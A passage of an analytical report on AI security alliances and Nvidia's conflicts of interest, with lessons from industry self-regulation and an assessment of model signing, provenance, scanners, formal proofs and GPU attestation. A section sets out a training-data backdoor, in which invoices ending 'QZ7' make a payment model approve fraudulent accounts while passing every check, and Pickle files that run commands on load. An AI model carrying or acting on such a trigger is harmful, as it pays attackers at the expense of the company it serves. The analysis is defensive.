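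Tools can favour a vendor without anyone intending it, because engineers test on the hardware they have and the result may run badly on anything else. Evidence of this would be a security tool that works fully only on Nvidia's chips, or fixes for AMD's chips that its maintainers leave waiting. An outsider could check in an afternoon by running the same tool on both, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Nvidia does supply a large part of the collection. Its August announcement describes its contributions as running "the length of the stack", and other members are already building on them. Several tools in the launch announcement come from elsewhere, though, including Microsoft's scanner for exploitable bugs and an identity framework to which HPE contributes. AMD, which would have the most obvious reason to complain about poor support for its chips, is not a member.

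The alliance's position and Nvidia's interest coincide most plainly in lobbying. The position would look distorted if the alliance asked for more than security requires, or kept quiet about rules that would improve security at Nvidia's expense. The launch announcement asks for things that help Nvidia's sales, and neither it nor the letter proposes anything that would bind a chip maker, such as independent testing of firmware or checks on where chips are. Nvidia's revenue may explain this pattern, but that is an inference, and the claim that the requests are bad for security is a weaker one. An alliance of volunteers with no chips to sell might have asked for much the same protection for open models.

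### How much the conflict matters

A company can make money from something that also benefits others. If a hospital uses a free tool to find a weakness in its AI agent, it doesn't matter to the hospital that Nvidia hoped to sell more chips. Nvidia also has a strong reason to want AI to be secure, because customers who are afraid of AI will buy less computing power.

This reason is strongest for other companies' products. Nvidia loses sales when a harness is badly built, and exposing the problem does it no harm. But publicising a flaw in Nvidia's own driver could delay orders and embarrass the company, while keeping quiet may do it no harm for months. Nvidia took seven months longer than Meta to fix a flaw that both had in their model-serving software, although there is no evidence that commercial motives caused the delay. A buyer can reasonably rely more on what the alliance publishes about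 agents than on an absence of reports about flaws in chips.

Nvidia also knows things about its products that hardly anyone else does. Outsiders can probe its firmware, but they lack the design documents, and only Nvidia can issue an official fix. An alliance without any hardware vendors would be more independent but would understand much less. That expertise is a reason to include Nvidia's engineers, but not to let Nvidia decide which of its flaws to examine or when to announce them. Other members could make those decisions after hearing from its engineers.

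The developers of closed models have revenue at stake too. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else can offer, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public when the open letter came out. Axios expects AI to become more like a commodity if open models win, which could squeeze both companies' margins. Restrictions on open models would protect closed developers from some of that competition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues, correctly, that the developer of an open-weight model can't recall or update it after release, and emphasising this also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. The open letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

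How a company makes money doesn't always predict what it says publicly, however. It predicts Nvidia's position and Anthropic's, but OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation, a technique its competitors can use to imitate its models. Google sells closed models and also rents out its own AI chips, so it has interests on both sides. Signing a letter also takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what a company will do when lawmakers are considering a bill.

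A more useful test is how much each proposal would burden the company making it. Anthropic has called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models, which would burden Anthropic itself, although a large developer can bear fixed testing costs more easily than a small one. The requests in the launch announcement and the letter would burden Nvidia very little. A request from Nvidia for independent tests of its own firmware and drivers would be much better evidence that it puts security ahead of sales.

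## Learning from earlier voluntary industry schemes

AI security alliances are too new for anyone to have measured how they affect their members' behaviour. Other industries have run voluntary schemes for decades, and economists have compared the firms inside them with the firms outside. A randomised trial has also tested the effect of changing who pays the inspector.

### Who joins, and whether they improve

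In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The program had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't say by how much. Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and the program didn't require outside verification.

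King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the scheme with the emissions reports that American factories must file by law. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then calculated how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level predicted by its size and line of business. This avoids penalising a firm for being large or for making products whose manufacture pollutes more.

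The roughly 130 firms that took part at the start were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than similar firms. Over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was small: 0.045 a year, on a scale where annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left during those years. These results show no sign that joining helped and only weak evidence that it hurt.

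Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the decline sped up after 1990 mostly among companies outside the scheme. In one estimate, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Anyone looking only at members would probably have called the scheme a success.

King and Lenox point out some weaknesses in their evidence. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study also didn't cover accidents or worker safety, where members may have done better.

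King and Lenox favour the explanation that poor performers have the most to gain from a respectable label (economists call this adverse selection) and that, once inside, a firm can do the paperwork and skip the expensive part. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others because the whole industry often shares the harm from one firm's failure. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

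The programme later changed. An industry representative told Duke's student newspaper (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they don't cover the reformed version.

Adverse selection is easier to see in a scheme that sells a label directly. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both charged websites for a privacy seal to show visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without the seals. Edelman measured trustworthiness with data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

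| Sites | Number | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so it was mild evidence that a site was untrustworthy. The difference remained significant when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

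TRUSTe also seems to have got worse as it grew. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 failed the tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006. (The table has a higher rate because it includes only the most popular sites.) Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites later exploited. He judged both groups by their recent behaviour, since nobody had tested the sites in 1998.

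TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor also measured different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. That is a fair defence of TRUSTe's honesty, but it doesn't help a visitor who took the seal to mean the site was safe.

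BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. It had three failures, where the average rate would predict about seven. That looks better, but chance could explain the difference. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate linked this seal to worse results, though this was not statistically significant either. The scheme issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

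### Who pays the checker

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue whenever it refused an applicant. According to Edelman, it revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to demand a change from a member. But BBBOnLine charged its members nearly as much, so Edelman's comparison of the two can't isolate the effect of payment.

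A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

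Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. In that half:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
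- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

About 29% of auditors' readings at plants that kept the old system falsely showed compliance. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result. In response, plants under the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

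The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another, because random checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win the next contract. Some false reporting continued under the new system. The regulator's powers also mattered. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, so plants had good reason to worry about an honest report.

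### Who picks the certifier

A company that wants an endorsement can often choose who gives it. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. As Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set it out, a product is worth a + b + c to its users. Here a is the appeal that everyone can see, b is hidden quality, and c is whatever the sponsor concedes to users, such as free licences. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, π(c). The model has three steps:

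1. The sponsor chooses a concession and a certifying body. Each body gives the sponsor's profit a weight α, which is higher for friendlier bodies.
2. The body learns b and endorses the product if a + b + c + απ(c) is at least zero.
3. Users, who can't see b, adopt the product if they expect an endorsed one to be worth at least zero to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10, and that a is −4, so users won't adopt the product without more information. An endorsement from a body that approves everything doesn't help, because b still averages zero. If the body rejects every product with b below −2, endorsed products have an average b of +4, just enough for users to adopt them, and the sponsor has a 60% chance of approval. If the sponsor also makes a concession worth 2 to users, it can use a less strict body that rejects only products with b below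 −6. Its chance of approval rises to 80%, but it earns less if it succeeds. A sponsor whose product has an a of +1 needs neither the concession nor a strict body.

Sponsors of weak products therefore need strict certifiers and must make large concessions, while sponsors of strong products can go to a friendly certifier and concede little. Chiao and colleagues tested this on nearly 60 standards bodies and found that those friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions. The pattern was weaker in fields with few competing bodies.

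In the model's terms, Nvidia's handover of the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation looks like a sponsor giving up some control and choosing a more credible host. But a strict body is valuable in the model because it rejects some products, and the alliance doesn't approve or reject anything. The model also assumes that users know how much the body favors the sponsor, which a buyer would have to guess without a published charter.

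### Who can refuse

Web browser makers are the best example of companies enforcing a shared rule against a large firm. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the encryption key belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Both belong to an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the minimum rules.

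Symantec ran several of these authorities. In December 2015 it told Google that it would stop following the Forum's rules for one of its root certificates, which are the basis for trusting all the certificates below them. Google announced that it would remove the root from its products (Sleevi, 2015, *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*). In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to a series of questionable Symantec certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems there. Google put the number of faulty certificates at 30,000 or more, according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017), and Symantec objected strongly to being singled out.

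Chrome began rejecting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and planned to reject the rest in October. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision to reject them as a consensus across browsers. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

The browser makers had this power because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned site owners that their sites would break in Chrome and other major browsers. The owners could buy replacement certificates from any other trusted authority, so browser makers could punish Symantec without shutting down its customers' sites. Google didn't depend on Symantec for income. Outsiders could also examine the certificates directly, which may be why the case needed no random inspections.

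Even so, the planned end of trust came 21 months after the forum post, because so many sites had to switch. A browser maker could also use this kind of power against a competitor. Written rules and a public debate make that harder but don't rule it out.

An industry body without such power can sometimes rely on a regulator's. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks.

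### How today's AI alliances compare

None of the AI security alliances seems to require members to meet a security standard before joining, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's website mentions no audits or penalties afterward. Akrites requires members to provide engineers and pay fees, which probably keeps out firms that only want the publicity but doesn't show that a member's own products are secure. An alliance that wants to grow quickly has reason to avoid a stricter test, since BBBOnLine had one and attracted few members.

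No alliance appears to pay anyone to check its members, so the question of independent payment hasn't come up yet. An alliance that starts certifying products could copy the Gujarat design. Members would pay into a common fund, the host would assign testing laboratories at random, and a second laboratory would repeat some of the tests. The Linux Foundation already collects fees from competitors, so it could plausibly run the fund. Members would probably resist the random assignment most, because they would lose control over who examines their products.

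Outsiders such as Oligo can test open-source code without asking permission, which partly substitutes for random checks. This works for an open harness but much less well for firmware or a closed model.

The Open Secure AI Alliance has published no rule for expelling members. Such a rule would not be enough on its own, since Responsible Care had one and never used it. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far an association of rivals can punish its members, so an AI alliance may have to leave serious penalties to others.

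The hardest condition to meet will be having a buyer able to refuse. A website could replace a Symantec certificate without rebuilding the site, but a company that has built its systems around Nvidia's chips can't switch so easily. The largest cloud companies are in a stronger position because they buy so much from Nvidia and several are designing their own chips. If they refused firmware that no independent laboratory had tested, Nvidia would have to take the demand for testing seriously. Hugging Face's position is a little like a browser's, since it could refuse to list model files that fail a security check, but its sale to Nvidia would make it a less independent judge of Nvidia's own models.

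### How far the evidence carries over

AI differs from chemicals, privacy seals and factory audits in some ways that matter a lot. American law forced chemical plants to publish their emissions, and King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI security has no comparable public record. Firms don't have to publish every weakness they find, and a product with no reported break-ins may be secure or may not have attracted a capable attacker. A label is probably easier to exploit in AI security than it was in the chemical industry, because a poor performer is less likely to get caught.

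The Gujarat result is the most reliable causal finding here, but Duflo and colleagues caution that it may not apply to other sectors. Their engineers could repeat a reading within a couple of weeks and expect a similar number. Two good security testers can find different flaws in the same agent, so it would be harder to distinguish honest disagreement from dishonest reporting, and difficult to pay testers for accuracy. Random assignment and payment from a common fund should transfer better, since they only require that the firm under test doesn't choose or pay the tester.

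The studies of Responsible Care and TRUSTe are about whether outsiders can treat membership as a good sign about a firm. They don't assess the quality of the tools an alliance produces, and a scanner that finds real flaws works just as well if a careless company wrote it. The Open Secure AI Alliance also doesn't sell a seal or describe its members as safe. TRUSTe's record will become much more relevant if the alliance introduces a badge, or if members start citing their membership when customers ask about security.

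## Checking what the software and model safeguards prove

Most safeguards an alliance distributes check a fairly narrow property. A valid signature on a model, for example, shows who released it, but buyers can easily mistake it for a sign that the model is safe.

### Safetensors and the files it replaces

Developers have long saved models in Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file. Qin, Li and colleagues explain in *DITTO* (2026) that an attacker can add instructions that import a function for running operating-system commands and call it. The attacker's command runs as soon as someone loads the model.

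Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face for storing model weights, has no place for executable code. The file begins with a header that lists each block of weights with its name, dimensions and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so opening the file can't run a hidden program unless the loader has a bug. The format doesn't restrict what the model does once it is running. It also doesn't cover other files in the same repository, which may include Python code that the model needs.

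*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had about 2.67 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026, and that Safetensors was slightly more common among the most downloaded models than among less popular ones. Qin and colleagues found Pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular of the 929, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. The repositories without Pickle files don't all use Safetensors, since other formats also hold only data.

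Repository owners have been slow to replace older model files. Hugging Face has a tool that offers to convert them to safetensors, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of the tool's proposals.

Hugging Face also scans Pickle files for malicious instructions. These scanners mostly compare the functions that a file imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones, which causes false alarms because harmless models sometimes need functions that attackers also use. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 706 harmless models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of them (25.1%), and Fickling flagged nearly all. ModelScan had a false alarm rate of only 4.2%, but it couldn't scan about 30% of the files, and it missed an attack that disguises which function the file is calling. All 21 files in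 the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were harmless.

A "safe" label can also be wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format, Skops. Hugging Face may have corrected this since, but a buyer should still ask whether the label means that a scanner read the file.

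Qin and colleagues built a better scanner, which follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then analyzes how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But they assembled the collection themselves, and attackers have not yet had a chance to adapt to the scanner. Nobody knows how many malicious models are on public hubs. The hundred or so that Cesarano and Monperrus mention are only those researchers had caught by February 2024.

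### Signing a model

A signature lets a user check whether a model has changed since its developer released it. The check uses hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the first step, in which a tool computes a hash for every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest. To verify the model, a user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

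OpenSSF has a specification for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing, and software that implements it. According to OpenSSF, it works with any model format, and developers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that connects the signature to that account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. The developer therefore has no long-lived key that could be stolen, and can check the log for signatures someone else made in their name.

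A valid signature proves that someone in control of a particular identity signed exactly these files. Sigstore's *Security model* says users can trust that the software's distributors "are who they say they are". A perfectly secure training system can still train on poisoned data, so Google (2025), which helped to develop model signing, claims too much when it argues that users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. LiteLLM's own release pipeline also signed the malicious version published in October.

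Some developers sign a model's weights but not the templates that surround a user's request. Anyone who can edit a template can change what the model does without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on such releases. Signing the whole release, and verifying the signature when the model runs, prevents this attack.

Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue, but customers also have to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that customers must set up verification themselves for the systems that download and run the models. Red Hat sells software that automates part of this. Nobody seems to have published the share of public models that are signed. It is probably small, because the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still had an "alpha" label in October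 2025.

People who run models on their own machines usually use a quantized copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to save memory. The original developer's signature doesn't cover this copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original.

An outsider could check by repeating the rounding and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the rounding, partly because the file format has no field for the compiler and its settings. The problem looks fixable, since Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly after working out two missing settings.

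### Build records, component lists and patches

A provenance record describes how someone made a file. The usual framework for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project. Its build levels concern how hard the record is to forge:

- At level 1, a record exists, stating what built the file and from which source.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates the record and signs it.
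- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach.

A level 3 record is good evidence that a particular service built this file from that source. If the source contains a backdoor, the file will contain it too, and the record will still be accurate. For a model, the "build" is the training run, and the record can include a hash of the dataset, which identifies the data but doesn't show that it is clean.

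Nvidia's contributions to the alliance don't always come with such records. The public Python package index shows no provenance for version 0.0.12 of Nvidia's agent framework NOOA, so users can't confirm from the index which source code it came from. There is no sign that anything is wrong with that version.

A tool produces a component list, often called a bill of materials, by recording the names and versions of the dependencies that a product declares. For an AI system, the list can also include models and datasets. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, the customer can search the list for that library instead of waiting for each supplier to reply. The common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that they describe a model's origins without any cryptographic verification. The customer also relies on the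 supplier to list everything.

Even an accurate list of declared dependencies doesn't show copied code. A customer worried about the flaw Oligo found could have searched the list for the original project without finding it.

Customers who learn that a library has a flaw need a fix that works with the version they have, because upgrading can break other software and regulated firms may have to keep a certified version. Lightwell, a paid service from IBM and Red Hat, is meant to provide such fixes. Red Hat adapts each fix to the customer's exact version, signs it and puts it in its own repository for the customer to download. According to Red Hat, the service launched in July 2026 with more than 6,500 repaired libraries.

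The signature shows that the patch came from Red Hat and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the patch fully fixes the flaw or that the library has no other flaws. The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* reports that customers who pay a premium decide what gets fixed first, so coverage may also be uneven. But Lightwell's users have a contract, so a buyer can ask what it provides if a patch is faulty.

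### Identifying a running program

The safeguards so far concern files. A running program also has to prove its identity to other systems, and a password stored in a configuration file is easy to steal. SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Nvidia lists both among the alliance's building blocks because HPE contributes to them.

In the invoice company, SPIRE would work like this:

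1. An administrator registers the invoice agent and describes how to recognise it, for example by its container image and the account it runs under.
2. SPIRE's central server verifies the machine, and a small SPIRE program on the machine examines any process that asks for an identity.
3. If the process matches the description, it receives a certificate that expires soon, often within an hour.
4. The agent presents the certificate to the payment system, which checks it and decides what the agent may do.

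The payment system can then confirm that the request comes from the program the administrator registered, but not that the agent is doing what the company wants. If a malicious email causes the agent to pay a fraudster, the request arrives with a valid identity. The identity is still useful, because the payment system can use it to limit what the agent may do and the company can use it to trace the request afterwards.

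### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose a developer trains the invoice model partly on examples from a data vendor. An attacker has slipped a few hundred invoices into the vendor's collection, all with reference numbers ending in "QZ7" and answers that approve payment to any bank account. The model learns to be careful about new bank accounts except when the reference number has that ending. It does well on the developer's tests because none of them include "QZ7".

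The developer is honest. It saves the weights with Safetensors, signs the complete release, uses a level 3 service to record the training run, and names the dataset in the component list. The customer verifies all of this and gives the agent an identity through SPIRE. When an invoice ending in "QZ7" arrives some weeks later, the agent still proposes to pay the attacker.

In a second case, the training data is clean, but an attacker breaks into the server that distributes the model and changes the weights after the developer has signed them.

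| Check | Poisoned during training | Altered after signing |
|---|---|---|
| File loads without running code | Pass | Pass |
| Hashes match the signed manifest | Pass | **Fail** |
| File matches its provenance record | Pass | **Fail** |
| Component list names the dataset | Pass | Pass |
| Agent has a valid identity | Pass | Pass |

The second attacker would find it hard to avoid detection. Changing the weights changes their hash, so they no longer match the manifest. If the attacker writes a new manifest, the developer's signature won't match it. Signing the new manifest from another account produces a valid signature under the wrong name, which the customer will catch if they told the verification tool which name to expect.

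The first attacker doesn't have to defeat any of these checks, because they compare the model with the developer's description of it, and that description is accurate. The poisoned behaviour was already in the weights when the developer computed the first hash. Repeating the quantization wouldn't help either because, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge, an honest conversion of malicious weights reproduces them faithfully.

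If someone later discovers the planted invoices, the records become useful because the dataset's hash shows which models to withdraw. Until then, unless a method for detecting backdoors from the weights finds this one, the customer's best protection is outside the model. The payment system could require a person to approve every new bank account, which would stop the payment whatever the model proposed.

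### Nvidia's NOOA and Microsoft's MDASH

Two tools from the alliance's launch announcement are closer to that kind of protection because they deal with what software does. In NOOA, a developer writes an agent as an ordinary Python object. The developer can write some of its actions in full, such as a 30-day refund rule, and leave others for a model to complete while the agent runs. The rules written in full don't change during the run, and the developer can test them like any other code.

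NOOA also logs the model's calls and the code it runs, which should help with audits. But according to its documentation, NOOA silently turns this logging off if the log viewer isn't running, so a company that needs an audit trail should check that logging is on.

The model acts by writing Python code. NOOA inspects this code and blocks certain modules before running it, but Nvidia warns that these checks are "not a containment boundary". Python's ordinary function for opening files can reach any file, and code can load blocked modules in other ways. The checks catch common mistakes but can't contain code written to get around them. Nvidia therefore tells users to run agents inside a container, a virtual machine or its own OpenShell, where the operating system enforces the limits.

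Vendors should describe safeguards this way. The warning states which property the tool lacks and where the user can get it. The user still has to do that work, and a sandbox has its own limits, since an agent permitted to send email from inside one can still send the wrong email.

MDASH is Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes five stages:

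1. Prepare: the system indexes the code and works out where an attacker could get in.
2. Scan: specialised AI agents look for possible flaws.
3. Validate: other agents argue for and against each finding.
4. Dedupe: the system merges findings that describe the same flaw.
5. Prove: where it can, the system builds an input that triggers the flaw, and runs it.

The last stage matters most to the people who must act on the results, because a working trigger is hard to dispute. In May 2026 Microsoft announced fixes for 16 Windows flaws, four of them critical, that its engineers had found with MDASH.

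| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Flaws planted in an unpublished driver | 21 of 21, no false alarms in one run |
| Past flaws in the Windows file clfs.sys | 96% of 28 |
| Past flaws in the Windows file tcpip.sys | 7 of 7 |
| CyberGym, a public benchmark with 1,507 tasks | 88.45% |

These are good results, but the samples are small. A scanner that finds only 65% of such flaws would find all seven about one time in twenty. Microsoft cautions that its results on past flaws don't predict how many future ones MDASH will find. CyberGym is much larger, but it gives MDASH a description of each flaw, so it tests MDASH's ability to reproduce known flaws more than its ability to discover new ones. Threatcop, a security vendor, reports that the score rose to 96.55% within three weeks.

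Outsiders also couldn't repeat the test on the driver, because the code was private and Microsoft was then offering MDASH only to a small group of customers. A report with no findings doesn't show that the code has no flaws.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

A mathematical proof can show that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, but writing one for a real program used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

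The work started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs libraries on huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into precise statements, and Claude wrote the proofs. A separate program, the Rocq proof checker, verified every step, so nobody has to rely on Claude for the proofs' correctness. The proofs cover every input up to 64 MB, which is far more inputs than any computer could test.

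Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No human could review that much, so the checker has to be reliable.

The proofs establish a narrow property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They do not cover functions that those programs never call. The proofs are for code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use, in a simplified model of Linux.

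Later work has started to close that last gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor design most servers use. The proof covers the compiled program rather than its source code, so a compiler bug can't undermine the result.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. If the invoice company's software reads "1,000" as 1, it pays the supplier far too little and exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such mistakes rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. To rule them out, someone has to write down exactly what the program should do.

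Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing the specification has become the hard part now that AI can write the proofs. The argument is sound, although their employer sells verification services. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. Following the standard is a much stronger property than not crashing, and Claude could prove it because the standard already existed.

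No such standard exists for deciding which invoices to pay, so a proof of this kind can't rule out the poisoned behaviour in the example. It could cover the software that reads the invoices, or the rule that sends new bank accounts to a person for approval. Even then, it would assume that the processor carries out every instruction as documented.

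## Checking the hardware that everything else relies on

To check a model's signature, a processor computes a hash of the model and compares it with the signed value. A tampered-with processor could report a match for any file. NIST therefore calls the physical platform the first layer of defence and says its protections give users a reason to trust the controls above it.

Signature checks normally run on a server's central processor (CPU), so tampering with a GPU wouldn't necessarily falsify them. But a GPU has to hold the model's weights, the customer's data and the answers in readable form while it works on them. Someone who controlled the GPU could copy any of these or change an answer. At the invoice company, a payment could go to the wrong account even though the model was clean and every signature was valid.

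Buyers can't inspect a chip by opening it. Vendors instead offer attestation, a statement signed by the chip about what hardware, firmware and software is running.

### What confidential computing protects

Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, which is meant for customers who rent machines they don't control. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing works on one of Nvidia's recent chip families. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory with keys the host's operating system never has. Nvidia's chips extend the protection to the GPU by encrypting the connection between CPU and GPU and the links between GPUs. This is designed to prevent the cloud company's administrators from reading the model, the prompts or the answers.

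The protection covers secrecy and tampering but not availability, because whoever runs the host can still switch the machine off. It also does not cover attackers who open the chip's packaging to probe the circuits inside.

### GPU attestation, step by step

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed how attestation works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has not published a full specification, so they combined the company's patents, talks, forum posts and partly open driver with their own measurements.

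1. **The key.** During manufacturing, the chip receives a unique secret key, burned into fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only one of the chip's security processors can use it. Nvidia issues a certificate for the key, which the buyer can check. The buyer can't check whether anyone kept a copy of the key, or whether the chip guards it properly.
2. **The start-up.** Unchangeable code in the chip loads a first piece of firmware and checks Nvidia's signature on it. Each piece then helps to check and start the next. The firmware is closed, so only Nvidia and those it chooses can review the source code.
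3. **The measurement.** The GPU computes hashes of its firmware and settings. It also mixes some of the firmware hashes with its secret key to produce another key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different one. All this happens inside the chip, and the buyer can't repeat it.
4. **The signed report.** The GPU puts its measurements in a report of 64 records and signs it with the attestation key. The buyer's software can check the signature, following a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
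5. **The verification service.** The buyer's software asks one Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and another for the correct hashes for that version of the firmware and driver. It then compares these with the report. The buyer can make the comparison, but has to take the correct values from Nvidia.

If everything matches, the buyer knows that a chip with a key from Nvidia is running firmware that Nvidia approved. This check should catch a cloud employee who has installed modified firmware, or a seller who passes off another chip as an H100.

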